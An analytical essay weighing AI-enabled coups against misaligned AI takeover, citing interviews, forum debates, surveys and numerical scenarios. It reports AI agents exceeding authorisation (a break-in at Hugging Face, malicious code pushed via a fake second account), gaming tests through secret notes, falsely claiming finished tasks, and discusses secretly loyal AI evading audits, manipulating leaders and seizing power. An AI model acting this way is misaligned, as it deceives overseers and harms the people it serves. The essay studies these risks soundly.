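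Anthropic's alignment audits look more encouraging. They put each model in many situations where it could misbehave, for instance by copying itself out of the company's control or by taking an easy way to cheat on a coding task. Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, with some ups and downs, newer models have been less willing to do these things, even though the company now uses far more reinforcement learning. Greenblatt accepted that this is real evidence of improvement and said he would be more worried if the scores were getting worse. But he thinks the models probably know that most of these situations are tests. An AI can usually do an easy task without cheating, so he would rather see how models behave on tasks at the edge of their abilities, where he has seen the most cheating.

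In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went well beyond what anyone had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt described from memory another case, in which Anthropic's Mythos tried to slip malicious code into a public software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the person in charge of the project objected, the model created a second account to vouch for the code. Patel said that OpenAI's internal systems used shared software to leave each other secret notes that helped them do well on tests, and that people took more than a month to notice.

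These incidents strongly support the claim that training can produce serious behaviour that developers neither want nor foresee. They also show AI agents deceiving people and working together without being told to. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the Hugging Face attack. Patel had doubted that large numbers of AIs would ever feel compelled to join a conspiracy, but METR's finding makes that somewhat easier to believe.

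The incidents are weaker evidence that AI systems seek power. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The other agents also seem to have been trying to do well on a particular test. Although the misconduct was serious, none of these accounts describes an AI trying to gain lasting control over people.

Still, the agents wanted access that nobody had given them because it was useful for something else. On the standard argument, this is how power-seeking begins. Patel used to find reward hacking less frightening because he thought training only strengthened the specific behaviour that had earned a reward. Taking over the world will never be part of anyone's training, so an AI would attempt it only if it cared about some objective and worked out for itself how to achieve it. Creating a fake ally to win an argument looked to him like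 that kind of improvisation. Greenblatt partly agreed. Researchers have shown that at least some models generally tend to pursue a high apparent score, but he suspects that most of these surprising acts resemble something the models encountered in training. He also says that AI companies reveal too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they have fixed the underlying problem or only hidden it.

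Greenblatt recounted that Google DeepMind found its models acting oddly depressed and repeatedly calling themselves failures. The trait came from data that earlier training had produced, and it survived even after the developers removed every visible example of it. A tendency to seek power could perhaps pass from one generation of models to the next in the same way and be as hard to remove, though there is no sign yet that this has happened.

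On the final step, a successful takeover, Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would need to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down. The recent evidence should therefore raise estimates of the chance that AI will have unintended goals, and raise estimates of power-seeking by less. It should leave the chance of a successful takeover by future systems almost as uncertain as before.

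### Whether alignment is too hard for the odds to be equal

Some people put the chance of a misaligned takeover so high that a coup must be much less likely. Soares, reviewing Carlsmith's report, put the chance of existential catastrophe at more than 77%. That leaves less than 23% for every other future, so a lasting human dictatorship could be at most about a third as likely. He expects society to respond so incompetently, even to clear warnings, that catastrophe would follow even if alignment were only moderately difficult.

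Greenblatt explained why the problem might get harder as AI improves. Developers can now see a model misbehave, find the part of training that caused it, and change that part. This stops working if the model can detect when it's being watched and its work is too complicated for anyone to judge. Patel thought society would surely stop and solve the problem if an AI killed a thousand people to increase a company's profits. Greenblatt could imagine the United States and China seeing such disasters, knowing they hadn't fixed the cause, and carrying on because each feared the other.

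Alexander gives the best reason to doubt that failure is nearly certain. He argues that an AI might solve the alignment problem before any AI could overpower humanity. The least intelligent AI that could solve it might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies for what would feel to them like centuries. A misaligned AI might sabotage the work, but it would also need to know how to give its successor its own goals. It would therefore have to do good alignment research in secret while showing people fake results, which is harder than just doing a bad job.

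Soares's side can answer that alignment research is unusually hard to check, while AI companies mostly train their systems on work with clear right answers. The systems might therefore become good enough to run an economy before they become good at alignment. Alexander takes this possibility seriously, but it makes failure plausible rather than nearly certain. In 2023, Christiano was skeptical of confidence on either side because nobody knew whether AI would learn to deceive its trainers, or whether honesty on easy questions would carry over to hard ones. Much more is known about cheating now, but it is still unclear whether honesty would carry over to hard questions.

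### Whether today's AI is too well behaved

The opposite view is that AI systems are much nicer than people feared, so the humans who control them are the greater danger. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, grants that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Alexander finds them surprisingly friendly. Patel compares training an AI to raising a child. Punishing children for stealing cookies sometimes teaches them to steal more carefully, but a whole generation doesn't grow up secretly plotting against its parents. Developers can also test an AI in thousands of situations and adjust it directly, which no parent can do with a child.

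Greenblatt replied that evolution gave children social instincts, and that AI goes through far more training in which cheating might be rewarded. He finds current AIs more likely than his human colleagues to pretend they have finished a task. Patel thought this might just be what anyone, including a teenager, does when given a task that is too hard. But Greenblatt pointed out that a well-aligned system could admit it was struggling.

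AI behaving well also does not necessarily make a coup more likely. If behaving well means doing whatever the user wants, it helps a would-be dictator, but if it means refusing to take part in serious wrongdoing, it makes both a coup and a takeover harder. Greenblatt fears that the most powerful people would override such refusals while everyone else would have to live with them. That would tilt the odds towards a coup, but the reason would be who sets the rules, and good behaviour in today's public models is little evidence about that.

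Alexander is fairly optimistic about alignment but doesn't conclude that a corporate coup is likely. He can't come up with a plausible story for one, because the chief executive would need help from alignment researchers and from security staff who ought to notice changes to the AI's values. He compares it to a hospital boss persuading doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. In Kastner's story, AI does the secret work, which avoids most of this problem, so Alexander's objection is strongest while companies still need human researchers. Alexander finds a government coup scarier, though he thinks Americans would have many chances to discover and prevent one.

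His numbers are a rare case of one person estimating both risks. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return want humanity gone, and a 30% chance that, if this doesn't happen, something else permanently curtails human potential. That is 30% of the remaining 80%, or 24% overall. But the 24% includes partly misaligned AI, nuclear war and engineered plagues as well as AI that serves an abhorrent regime, so the share for human rulers must be smaller, and may be much smaller. It also excludes tolerable dictators. Alexander thinks most dictators would be tolerable, since a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals has little reason to be cruel. On his view, coups could be considerably more likely than disasters caused by coups.

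## How each outcome changes the chance of the other

Success in alignment research could make a coup more likely, because a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys him. On AXRP, Filan raised this as a puzzle about the simplest presidential coup, in which military robots just follow the president's orders.

Davidson replied that misalignment deters a plotter only if the plotter knows about it. People who worry about misalignment mostly expect misaligned systems to look aligned, so Davidson doubts that solving alignment would make coups much more common. He made an exception for the case where everyone would otherwise have known that alignment was unsolved. Solving it would then raise the risk of a coup, because it would remove a plotter's reason to hesitate.

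How alignment research affects coups therefore depends on what it produces. A test that exposes hidden goals in a misaligned AI would deter plotters and also help prevent a takeover. A better training method for an AI that everyone already trusts wouldn't deter anyone, but it would change who ends up in power after a coup. A method that visibly works would make a takeover less likely but a coup more tempting.

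Whether developers aim for obedience or for good values also matters. In the comments on the post by Davidson and colleagues, some readers suggested giving AI its own values so that it would refuse to help with a coup. One commenter objected that nobody could correct such an AI if its values turned out to be terrible. The commenter also thought that this protection against coups would probably lead straight to an AI takeover if the AI were strong enough, because many people would always disagree with its values and it would have no other way to enforce them.

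According to one reply, companies already train AI to refuse to help build bombs, and refusing to help with coups is a natural extension. But by the reply's own account, as AI gets smarter and has to resist cleverer attempts to subvert it, this training gives it more and more values of its own, and eventually becomes unsafe unless people get better at teaching values. The trade-off is real but milder than the objection suggests, because an AI can refuse to take part in a coup without being willing to seize power to stop one.

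### Secret loyalty and misalignment, step by step

In the interview that Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson said that an AI secretly loyal to a chief executive is very similar to an AI that secretly wants power for itself. The main difference is where the goal comes from.

| Step | Secretly loyal AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the goal | An executive puts it there | It emerges from training by accident |
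| Passing tests | Its trainers can teach it how | It has to work out how by itself |
| Reaching later models | It gives its successors the same loyalty | It gives its successors its own goals |
| Reaching the army | It designs military systems, perhaps with the executive's help | It designs military systems, perhaps after manipulating people into helping |
| Seizing power | It uses those systems to take control | It uses those systems to take control |
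| Afterwards | It hands power to the executive | It keeps power |

The chance of exposure depends heavily on where the goal came from. An executive who plants a secret loyalty in a model could be exposed by records of the training data, employees who run their own tests, or stored copies of the model. Davidson imagined on AXRP that someone might invent a new test five years later, run it on an old copy and discover the loyalty. If a goal emerged by accident, there is no instruction to find. Such a goal is also more likely to appear at several companies at once, because they train their systems in similar ways, whereas one executive's plot gives little reason to suspect plots at other companies.

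Many of the same defences work against both, because the later steps are similar. In the comments on the Davidson and colleagues post, a reply defending the coup report lists alignment audits, security against tampering with models, and clear rules for AI in the army and government. Measures that stop an insider from planting a loyalty in an AI also make it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its goals to its successors. Davidson said on AXRP that the emphasis differs somewhat, because people worried about misalignment look for AI running where nobody authorised it, while people worried about coups care more about what authorised users are doing. Monitoring every large use of computing power would help with both.

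Because these defences reduce both risks, the two risks rise and fall together. A country with good audits and strong security is safer from both than a country without them. A few measures, such as merging all the developers into one project, are exceptions because they don't reduce both risks. The shared defences partly offset the tendency of better alignment to leave more room for coups.

Filan hoped that building a secret loyalty into an AI would scare the person who ordered it, because an AI that can hide a goal might also be hiding one from the company that built it. Davidson answered that being able to deceive is different from being inclined to, and that the company might have examined the AI's inner workings throughout training and found no sign that it had goals of its own. He added that the ability itself may be narrow, so an AI that has learned to pass particular tests, along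 with the cruder ones that outsiders use, might still fail a sophisticated test that nobody taught it to pass.

This answer is fair for a company that keeps such a test in reserve, but weaker for a lone executive working in secret, who may need the AI's help to design the test, run it and explain the results.

### Coups that help a misaligned AI

The two risks can also combine in a single event. Docker asked Davidson whether a misaligned AI might trick a president or chief executive into staging a coup on its behalf. Davidson thought someone who seizes power most likely wanted it already, since many heads of state and technology executives are plainly hungry for power. In the Cognitive Revolution version of the interview, he said he doesn't particularly expect AI to reach "hypnotic level persuasion", though he is very uncertain. But he found it very plausible that an AI could encourage someone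 already tempted, then carry out the coup in a way that let the AI take power later.

The reply defending the coup report describes a misaligned AI that increases its own influence by offering ambitious people more power. The reply calls this divide and rule, and compares it to the methods of the conquistadors. The AI has less to offer these people if institutions can stop them from grabbing power illegitimately.

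A coup could also help a misaligned AI that had never encouraged it. According to the same reply, a plotter would probably have advanced AI work out how to conceal its loyalties and cheat on alignment audits. He would probably also get one company's AI into the army, deploy it widely without proper safeguards, and follow its plans without fully understanding them or asking anyone else to check them. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the coup report who works at Redwood Research, says a plotter couldn't easily use people to keep the AI under control, because most people would oppose what he was doing. The plotter would have to trust the AI with a great deal of power when the fewest people were watching it.

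Afterwards, the AI might keep the human leader as a figurehead. In Finnveden's example, the AI systems will almost certainly end up in control eventually, but for now a leader who believes he is in charge is convenient for international politics. Finnveden wasn't sure whether to call this a human takeover or an AI takeover, and noted that the answer affects any claim about how one kind of takeover changes the odds of the other.

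### A hundred imagined worlds

An invented example shows how much the answer can matter. In 30 of 100 imaginary worlds with superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned but looks the same as the aligned AI in the other 70. Somebody attempts a coup in a fifth of each group, so there are 6 attempts with misaligned AI and 14 with aligned AI.

For simplicity, suppose every coup succeeds at first. In the 14 coup worlds with aligned AI, the plotter stays in power. In the 6 with misaligned AI, the AI eventually removes him. Another 24 worlds have misaligned AI but no coup, and the AI takes over in half of them, or 12. In the remaining 68 worlds, neither a plotter nor an AI seizes power.

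Whether coups or takeovers are more common depends entirely on what we do with the six worlds that have both:

| How the six worlds count | Coups | AI takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| As coups only, because a human seized power first | 20 | 12 |
| As both | 20 | 18 |
| As AI takeovers only, because the AI ended up in power | 14 | 18 |

Two forecasters could agree about what happens in all 100 worlds and still disagree about which risk is greater if they count the six worlds differently. The AI Futures Project does not count them as coups in its guesses about a dictatorial chief executive. Davidson put each risk at 10% without giving a rule for such cases.

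The example also shows how the risks can depend on each other even when plotters ignore alignment. AI takes over in 6 of the 20 worlds with a coup attempt (30%) and in 12 of the 80 without one (15%). A coup attempt doubles the chance of an AI takeover here because it gives a misaligned AI an easier route to power.

Now suppose that better research halves the number of worlds with misaligned AI, from 30 to 15, and everything else stays the same. There are still 20 coup attempts, but only 3 of them use misaligned AI. AI takeovers fall from 18 to 9, while coups that leave a human in charge rise from 14 to 17. The research is clearly worthwhile, since 26 worlds end badly instead of 32. But coups that leave a human in charge go from being less common than AI takeovers to being almost twice as common.

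Manipulation by AI has a different effect. If misaligned AI tempts enough people in the 30 worlds where it exists to raise the rate of coup attempts there from a fifth to a third, those worlds have 10 coups instead of 6, which brings the total across all worlds to 24. AI takeovers rise from 18 to 20. The number of plotters who stay in power is still 14, because the extra plotters are all working for an AI that will replace them.

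### Whether a coup could prevent a takeover

If a human seizes power first and keeps it, AI can't take over. In the discussion of the post by Davidson and colleagues, one commenter responded to Davidson's claim that coups would deserve more work even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. On that assumption, the commenter wrote, a human takeover "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity". The commenter argued that it would end the race between developers, which creates most of the risk of AI takeover, so preventing coups could do more harm than good.

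The arithmetic is simple. Give the future a value of 1 if nobody takes over, 0 if AI does, and 0.9 if a human does. If the chance of an AI takeover is p, a future without a coup is worth 1 − p on average. A coup that rules out AI takeover is worth 0.9, so it is better when

0.9 > 1 − p, which means p > 10%.

Many of the forecasters who worry about AI put the chance of AI takeover above 10%, so on these assumptions they ought to welcome a coup. The argument holds only if human takeovers would replace AI takeovers and safe futures in equal proportion, a condition the discussion also states.

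Finnveden rejected this condition. He agreed that the chance of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the race within that country would be over. But he pointed out that a successful coup also tests alignment, because the plotter gives AI enough power to overthrow a government, with hardly anyone supervising it, and the AI gives that power back. That would suggest alignment was probably going well and AI takeover was unlikely even without the coup. Human takeovers would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

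In the hundred worlds, this effect is as strong as it could be. All 14 plotters who stay in power have aligned AI, so none of them has prevented an AI takeover. If nobody attempted a coup, those 14 worlds would be safe, and so would 3 of the 6 in which a coup went wrong, because a misaligned AI takes over only half the time without a plotter's help.

| | AI takeover | Lasting human takeover | Neither | Average value |
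|---|---|---|---|---|
| With coups | 18 | 14 | 68 | 0.806 |
| Without coups | 15 | 0 | 85 | 0.85 |

Preventing coups improves the average future, even though the chance of AI takeover is above 10% in both rows and a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

A defender of the pre-emption argument can fairly reply that the example stops too early. AI that is aligned today might have a misaligned successor if the race continues, and a dictator could stop the race. But even if a dictator removed that danger completely, the coups would prevent as much harm as they cause only if AI would otherwise have taken over later in about 31% of the 14 worlds. The harm they cause includes three extra AI takeovers as well as what the dictators do.

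### Whether the race would end

Another participant in the discussion doubted that a coup would reduce the remaining risk by much, for three reasons. First, a coup in one country doesn't end the race between countries, so reckless competition could continue. Second, the AI might not really have handed back power. If it had found humans useful for taking over the United States, it might go on using them until it was stronger. Third, a coup would be evidence that AI was less likely to be aligned. It would mean the world had failed to prevent something almost nobody wants, despite having practical ways to do so. Some of those measures, such as security and alignment audits, also guard against misaligned AI. A world that had neglected them would probably have neglected basic alignment work too.

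On the international race, Finnveden replied that AI must already be very capable by the time it can enable a coup. If the country had a large lead, its new ruler could probably soon end that race as well, and someone willing to overthrow his own government would probably be willing to do it. He accepted that this fails if the race is close. The pre-emption argument therefore requires a coup in the United States to produce a ruler who can stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, which comes close to taking over the world.

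If AI takeover remains possible after the coup, the break-even point also rises. Let r be the chance that AI takes over later anyway. The coup is then worth 0.9 × (1 − r), so it is better than no coup only when

p > 0.1 + 0.9r.

The threshold is 19% with a remaining risk of 10%, and nearly 33% with a remaining risk of 25%. The value of p has to be the chance of AI takeover in the worlds where the coup would succeed and the ruler would keep his power. Finnveden argues that this chance is lower than the overall chance of AI takeover.

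His argument is weaker if a misaligned AI might keep the plotter as a figurehead. In the hundred worlds, if a misaligned AI always removes the plotter at once, any ruler who still seems to be in charge a year later has aligned AI. If it keeps him as a figurehead half the time, 17 rulers seem to be in charge and 3 of them, or 18%, are figureheads. If it always keeps him, the share is 6 out of 20, or 30%. That is the same as the proportion of all hundred worlds with misaligned AI, so seeing a ruler apparently in charge would be no evidence that the AI is aligned.

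Accounting for neglect could even reverse the conclusion. Suppose careless worlds are more prone to both problems, so that coup attempts are twice as common where AI is misaligned, making 12 attempts instead of 6. If the misaligned AI always kept its figurehead, 12 out of 26 apparent rulers, or 46%, would have misaligned AI. News of a successful coup should then make people more worried about alignment.

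Finnveden's claim that human takeovers mostly replace safe futures would hold if takeovers with a human figurehead counted as AI takeovers, because the remaining human takeovers would all involve AI that really obeys. But he noted that this definition doesn't change in practice how much a coup would reduce the risk of AI ending up in control.

He did agree with the critics that anyone who thinks human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover should check how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. The reply defending the coup report also concedes this, but argues that most such measures reduce both risks. It adds that the possibility of a human takeover makes the race worse, because developers and governments have more to gain from winning and more to fear from losing if the winner can dominate everyone else. Preventing coups could therefore slow the race, whereas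 the pre-emption argument relies on a dictator to stop it.

Fear of coups could backfire too. One commenter described a cynical scenario in which leaders respond to the danger by putting their allies in charge of AI companies and speeding up the race with China. A second said this amounts to staging a coup before anybody else can. A third argued that the strategy is poor even for the ambitious, because only one person or a small group can win and allies may turn on each other. Most leaders would do better to cooperate in preventing any coup, but they may not see it that way. The first commenter noted that during the Cold War, both superpowers kept supporting foreign dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

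### Which outcome would be worse

The pre-emption argument depends on the assumption that human takeover would be much less bad than AI takeover, but Davidson isn't sure it would be less bad at all. In the Forethought note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he points out that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward AI for being kind and honest and can watch it much more closely. A human ruler might also be sadistic or vengeful, and might make disastrous mistakes that a superhuman AI would avoid. Davidson admits an AI takeover would suggest that alignment had failed badly. But he thinks whether an AI seizes power depends more on its respect for law and cooperation than on its ultimate goals, so developers might have failed to teach it restraint and still have taught it fairly good values. Overall, he leans towards thinking AI takeover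 would be less bad.

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought note, evhub made the main objection, which is that this holds only if alignment is easy. Training that mostly rewards results could produce much worse values than training that rewards kindness, a concern Davidson also raises in his note. If alignment is hard, AI is more likely to take over and likely to do more harm if it does. Another commenter argued that AI is much more likely than people to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants that. Others replied that a dictator who no longer needed people might replace most of them with AI. Even if the two risks are equally likely, they may not be equally important, because one outcome may be worse than the other. On AXRP, Davidson gave both risks about the same probability but ranked coups "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance.

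## How AI timelines and the speed of progress shift the comparison

If very capable AI arrives later, any AI-enabled coup or misaligned takeover would come later too. The speed of AI progress after that point, and how soon governments and armies rely on AI, affect the two risks less equally.

### Arrival, speed and deployment

If very capable AI arrives in 2045 instead of 2030, researchers get 15 more years to work on alignment, and legislators get the same extra time to write rules for military robots. Researchers will probably use the time, but legislators may not, and the checks on a president could weaken further in the meantime. The risk of a coup also depends partly on who happens to be in office when the AI arrives. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if AI advances rapidly during a presidency, the president may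 not need to do much to end up able to seize permanent control.

Faster improvement makes both risks worse, but for different reasons. With misalignment, developers may go from systems too weak to be dangerous to systems too strong to stop, with little time in between to learn from mistakes. In a comment on *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case that AI threatens catastrophe, one critic thought the argument relied on very fast progress and raised the possibility of a three-year window for working on AGI close to human level. In that time, developers could catch a lot of bad behaviour in systems that couldn't yet overpower anyone.

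The speed of AI progress also affects the risk of a coup by changing what people expect of one another. Leaders hold back partly because they will face voters again in two years, or because their opponents might retaliate once in power. According to the LessWrong essay on executive power, those expectations no longer restrain leaders if AI could settle who rules before the next election. A president may also fear losing control to AI systems, a rival faction or a foreign power, and may no longer think it safe to leave office. The essay grants that democracies have survived existential threats with their institutions intact. But they usually had a clear external enemy, and people expected normal politics to return afterwards.

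A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* doubted that speed would be enough. They argued that even if a company secretly built superintelligence, it would still need human cooperation to run a society, and that the United States failed to get that cooperation in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite overwhelming military superiority. This argument counts more against a coup than against a misaligned takeover, because a dictator usually wants a working country and a misaligned AI might not need one. The argument also weakens as AI becomes able to do the work of people who refuse to cooperate.

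Governments and armies might take years to adopt AI that already exists. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls regulation a very strong reason to expect a long delay between AGI and its widespread use. But the delay might be short, because AGI could do the work that slows adoption today. A company could sign a contract one day and have the AI start integrating itself into the company's systems the next. An army would probably be slower, since it would also need robots.

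The comparison shifts most when AI improves and is adopted at different speeds. If AI improves quickly while the army stays human, a president gains little from AI that is loyal only to him, and the danger comes from whoever has exclusive access to the best AI, and from the AI itself. If AI improves slowly while the army automates quickly, a president could use obedient robots to stage a coup, but a misaligned takeover wouldn't be possible because the robots would be far too limited to have plans of their own.

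### A window that may close

Davidson expects the danger of a coup to rise and then pass. On Cognitive Revolution, he said that society could end up much safer from coups than today's democracies are. The AI that governments and armies have deployed by then would provide this safety. If those systems follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, a would-be dictator gains nothing by replacing his officials with them, because they may be harder to intimidate. Davidson concedes that a majority could still vote to give up democracy.

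In Davidson's optimistic scenario, governments and companies hand much of their work to law-abiding AI before progress becomes very fast, so safeguards are in place by the time a few people could otherwise get far ahead of everyone else. If progress speeds up first, they hand over the work during an emergency, when a president or chief executive is best placed to decide whom the systems obey. He told AXRP that a country can't put off this decision while it automates its army. Whoever sets up the military systems will have determined how they act in a constitutional crisis, perhaps without thinking about it.

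Davidson expects the danger to come and go within about four years, and he thinks there may be no election in that time to correct a mistake. In the United States, that could happen only if the window is short or starts at a bad time. Presidential elections take place every four years, so a four-year window that starts on a random date will almost certainly include one. A two-year window has a 50% chance of missing one, and a one-year window has a 75% chance. Congressional elections take place every two years, so a one-year window has a 50% chance of missing those. Davidson adds that politicians care about future elections throughout their terms, though this helps only while they expect the next one to count.

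An invented yearly risk shows why the length of the window matters. If the chance of a coup is h each year, the chance of at least one over T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

At 3% a year, the cumulative probability is about 9% over three years and 26% over ten. If the window stays open, it reaches 60% after thirty.

Fast progress shortens the window, which lowers the total risk if the yearly risk stays the same. But the yearly risk may rise, because a short window may contain the same temptations and opportunities as a long one. If the window shrinks from ten years to three and the yearly risk triples from 3% to 9%, the total risk barely falls, from 26% to 25%. In this example, fast progress reduces the total risk only if it raises the yearly risk by less than about a factor of three. The increase could be larger than that if fast progress also keeps courts and voters from reacting in time.

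A misaligned takeover could also have a limited window, but it may not close when the window for a coup does. Suppose a country fills its army with AI that refuses to help anyone stage a coup. If the AI is aligned, the country is much safer from both dangers. If it only appears aligned, the country has prevented human coups by giving a misaligned AI control of its weapons. A coup could therefore be more likely than a misaligned takeover while armies are automating, but less likely afterwards.

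### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Whether the window lasts one year or ten depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development. In July 2025, when Docker asked about the next five years, Davidson said he couldn't rule out that AI would automate AI research in three years, that a few people would control superintelligence in four, and that somebody would use it to take power in five, or about 2030.

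An estimate from spring 2026 makes that schedule look too fast. According to *Monday AI Radar 21*, a roundup of AI news, AI was making Anthropic's engineers 1.75 times as fast but speeding up the company's AI research as a whole by only 1.2 times. At that rate, a year's progress takes ten months. Davidson gives a 40% chance to the scenario in which software alone produces three years of progress in four months, or nine times the normal pace.

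The difference between 1.75 and 1.2 suggests that engineering isn't what holds research back most. Suppose engineering accounts for a share f of the time that research takes, and nothing else has sped up. Then

1 / (1 − f + f/1.75) = 1.2,

which gives an f of about 39%. Even if engineering took no time at all, research would then be only about 1.6 times as fast as before. To go much faster, a company would also have to speed up everything else, such as waiting for large experiments to finish. The same roundup describes Seb Krier as sceptical that AI will improve itself as quickly as some people think. He complains that they acknowledge the practical frictions and then treat them as secondary.

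These figures describe one company at one moment, and the speed-up could grow. According to the roundup, it is too early to tell whether this is the start of runaway progress or whether other bottlenecks will prevent it.

Even if AI research sped up enormously, a chief executive might not be able to use it for a coup until late in the process. Davidson told AXRP that for most of that period, an executive who was considering making the AI secretly loyal to him might keep concluding that he would get caught. By the time the AI was clever enough to find a plan that works, it might also be clever enough to take over for itself. A president who openly demands obedient robots doesn't have to wait as long.

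### Whether authoritarian rule needs weaker AI

Reistad, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concentrated power is frightening because it doesn't require superintelligence, or even AGI. Reistad's post *The Front-Running Catastrophe* says a stable totalitarian state would need surveillance of everyone, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security. These technologies require "strictly weaker AI" than those a misaligned AI would need to cause human extinction.

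If this is right, slowing AI down should reduce the risk of a misaligned takeover by more than it reduces the risk of a coup. Suppose that, at the current pace, AI will be good enough to support authoritarian rule in 5 years and good enough to take over in 15. Suppose also that each outcome has a 1% chance per year once AI is good enough for it. The chances over the next 20 years are then:

| Pace of progress | AI-enabled coup | Misaligned takeover |
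|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 14% | 5% |
| Half the current pace | 10% | 0% |

If progress is half as fast, AI becomes capable of a takeover in 30 years instead of 15, which is after the period ends. It becomes capable of enabling a coup in 10 years instead of 5, so a coup with AI's help is still possible for half of the period. The time between the two dates also doubles, from 10 years to 20, which raises the chance of a coup before AI is capable of a takeover from about 10% to 18%. Slower progress gives people more time to protect against both dangers, but it also gives a ruler more time to misuse AI that can't yet take over on its own.

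Davidson's account supports part of this argument. He said on Cognitive Revolution that a government could already do a lot of surveillance and online censorship with the AI of 2025, and that this could make existing democratic decline considerably worse. Limited drones might also be enough for a military coup, but he asked why the rest of the military wouldn't take back control after a while. The plotters would probably need some other source of legitimacy, such as a sitting president who supported them and pressed the army not to intervene.

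The most extreme coups need much more capable AI. A secret loyalty more or less requires AI to do most AI research, and one person can rule without depending on anybody only if AI and robots replace soldiers and workers. Davidson doesn't think today's surveillance tools would be enough for that kind of rule. AI this capable might be close to what a misaligned takeover requires, so there may be only a short period when AI could give a ruler absolute power but couldn't take over itself.

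The essay on executive power gives the best reason to think that weaker AI would be enough for a coup. Stalin, Mao and arguably Xi Jinping reached positions from which no rival could realistically remove them, and AI didn't put them there. On this view, AI only has to help an American president move the country towards that kind of regime, and more powerful systems could later make his rule permanent. This is plausible for a president who is already weakening the courts and Congress. But Stalin and Mao didn't start from an old democracy with working elections, so AI that can keep a dictator in power may not be enough to turn an elected president into one.

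Reistad's comparison also has a problem with misaligned AI, which could take over without causing extinction. According to the essay, the AI's simplest strategy would probably be to persuade or manipulate a president, who already controls the security services. An AI that succeeded would need little more physical power than a human plotter, though it would need to be very good at manipulation and at hiding its goals. The gap between the two levels of ability is therefore probably narrower than Reistad suggests, and slower progress would affect the comparison less than it does in the table.

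*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* argues more broadly that power could concentrate without misaligned AI or bad actors if AI makes its owners more productive, their advantage keeps growing, and politics reacts too slowly. It says these conditions are easier to meet than those for a catastrophe from misalignment. That may be true of concentrated wealth and influence, but somebody could own most of the economy and still obey the courts. A coup also requires someone to seize power illegitimately, and the post's conditions don't by themselves make that more likely.

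### Timeline forecasts and the summit survey

The leaders surveyed before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave median dates of 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance. Researchers who answered the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave much later dates for a 50% chance, with the middle half running from around 2045 to after 2120. The two groups answered different questions. The 2023 survey asked about full automation of tasks or occupations, while the summit's organisers asked when machines could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

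The summit's definition includes a lot of manual work, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. That gap matters for coups because it leaves a few years in which AI could do the planning and hacking but couldn't yet replace soldiers on the ground. Individual forecasters can also be very unsure. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. With such a wide range, any estimate of either risk "in the next ten years" depends partly on a guess about when superintelligence will arrive.

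Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into addressing misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. At first sight, this fits the idea that slower progress reduces the risk of a takeover more than the risk of a coup.

But this question was about resources, and timelines can change people's answers without changing how likely they think each outcome is. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 might want every available researcher on alignment now because there is no time to train new ones. Someone who expects it in 2040 could think a misaligned takeover is just as likely but assume that the field will grow without extra help.

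Survey respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25. In a simple linear model, timelines would account for about 6% (the correlation squared) of the variation in this group's risk estimates.

### Claude Mythos and restricted release

In spring 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* reports that the model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for more than 25 years in an operating system known for exceptional security. Anthropic gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

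The post argues that Mythos makes some coups more plausible, mainly because fewer people would be needed to disrupt important systems at a decisive moment. It describes Glasswing as a useful precedent for strengthening defences first, but raises the concern that Glasswing lets one private company decide who can use a strategically important technology and who can protect themselves against it. It doesn't specify how much anyone should raise their estimate.

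*The coup that arrived early* argues that the release is the opposite of the open oversight Davidson and his co-authors recommended. It says their report offers no clear way to tell a responsible restricted release from the exclusive access the report warns about, though it doesn't accuse Anthropic of acting badly. A Stimson Center commentary, *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, also argues that limiting access concentrates control over AI in a few companies, while governments neglect defences that would help everyone. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) shares the worry about giving advanced AI only to a "blessed few", but accepts narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

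Two comments on *The policy surrounding Mythos marks an irreversible power* make a company coup look less likely. One reader expected the US government to insist on privileged access and some control before it let a company keep a secret model far stronger than anything the public had. Another thought OpenAI seemed inclined to release a model as strong as Mythos if it had one.

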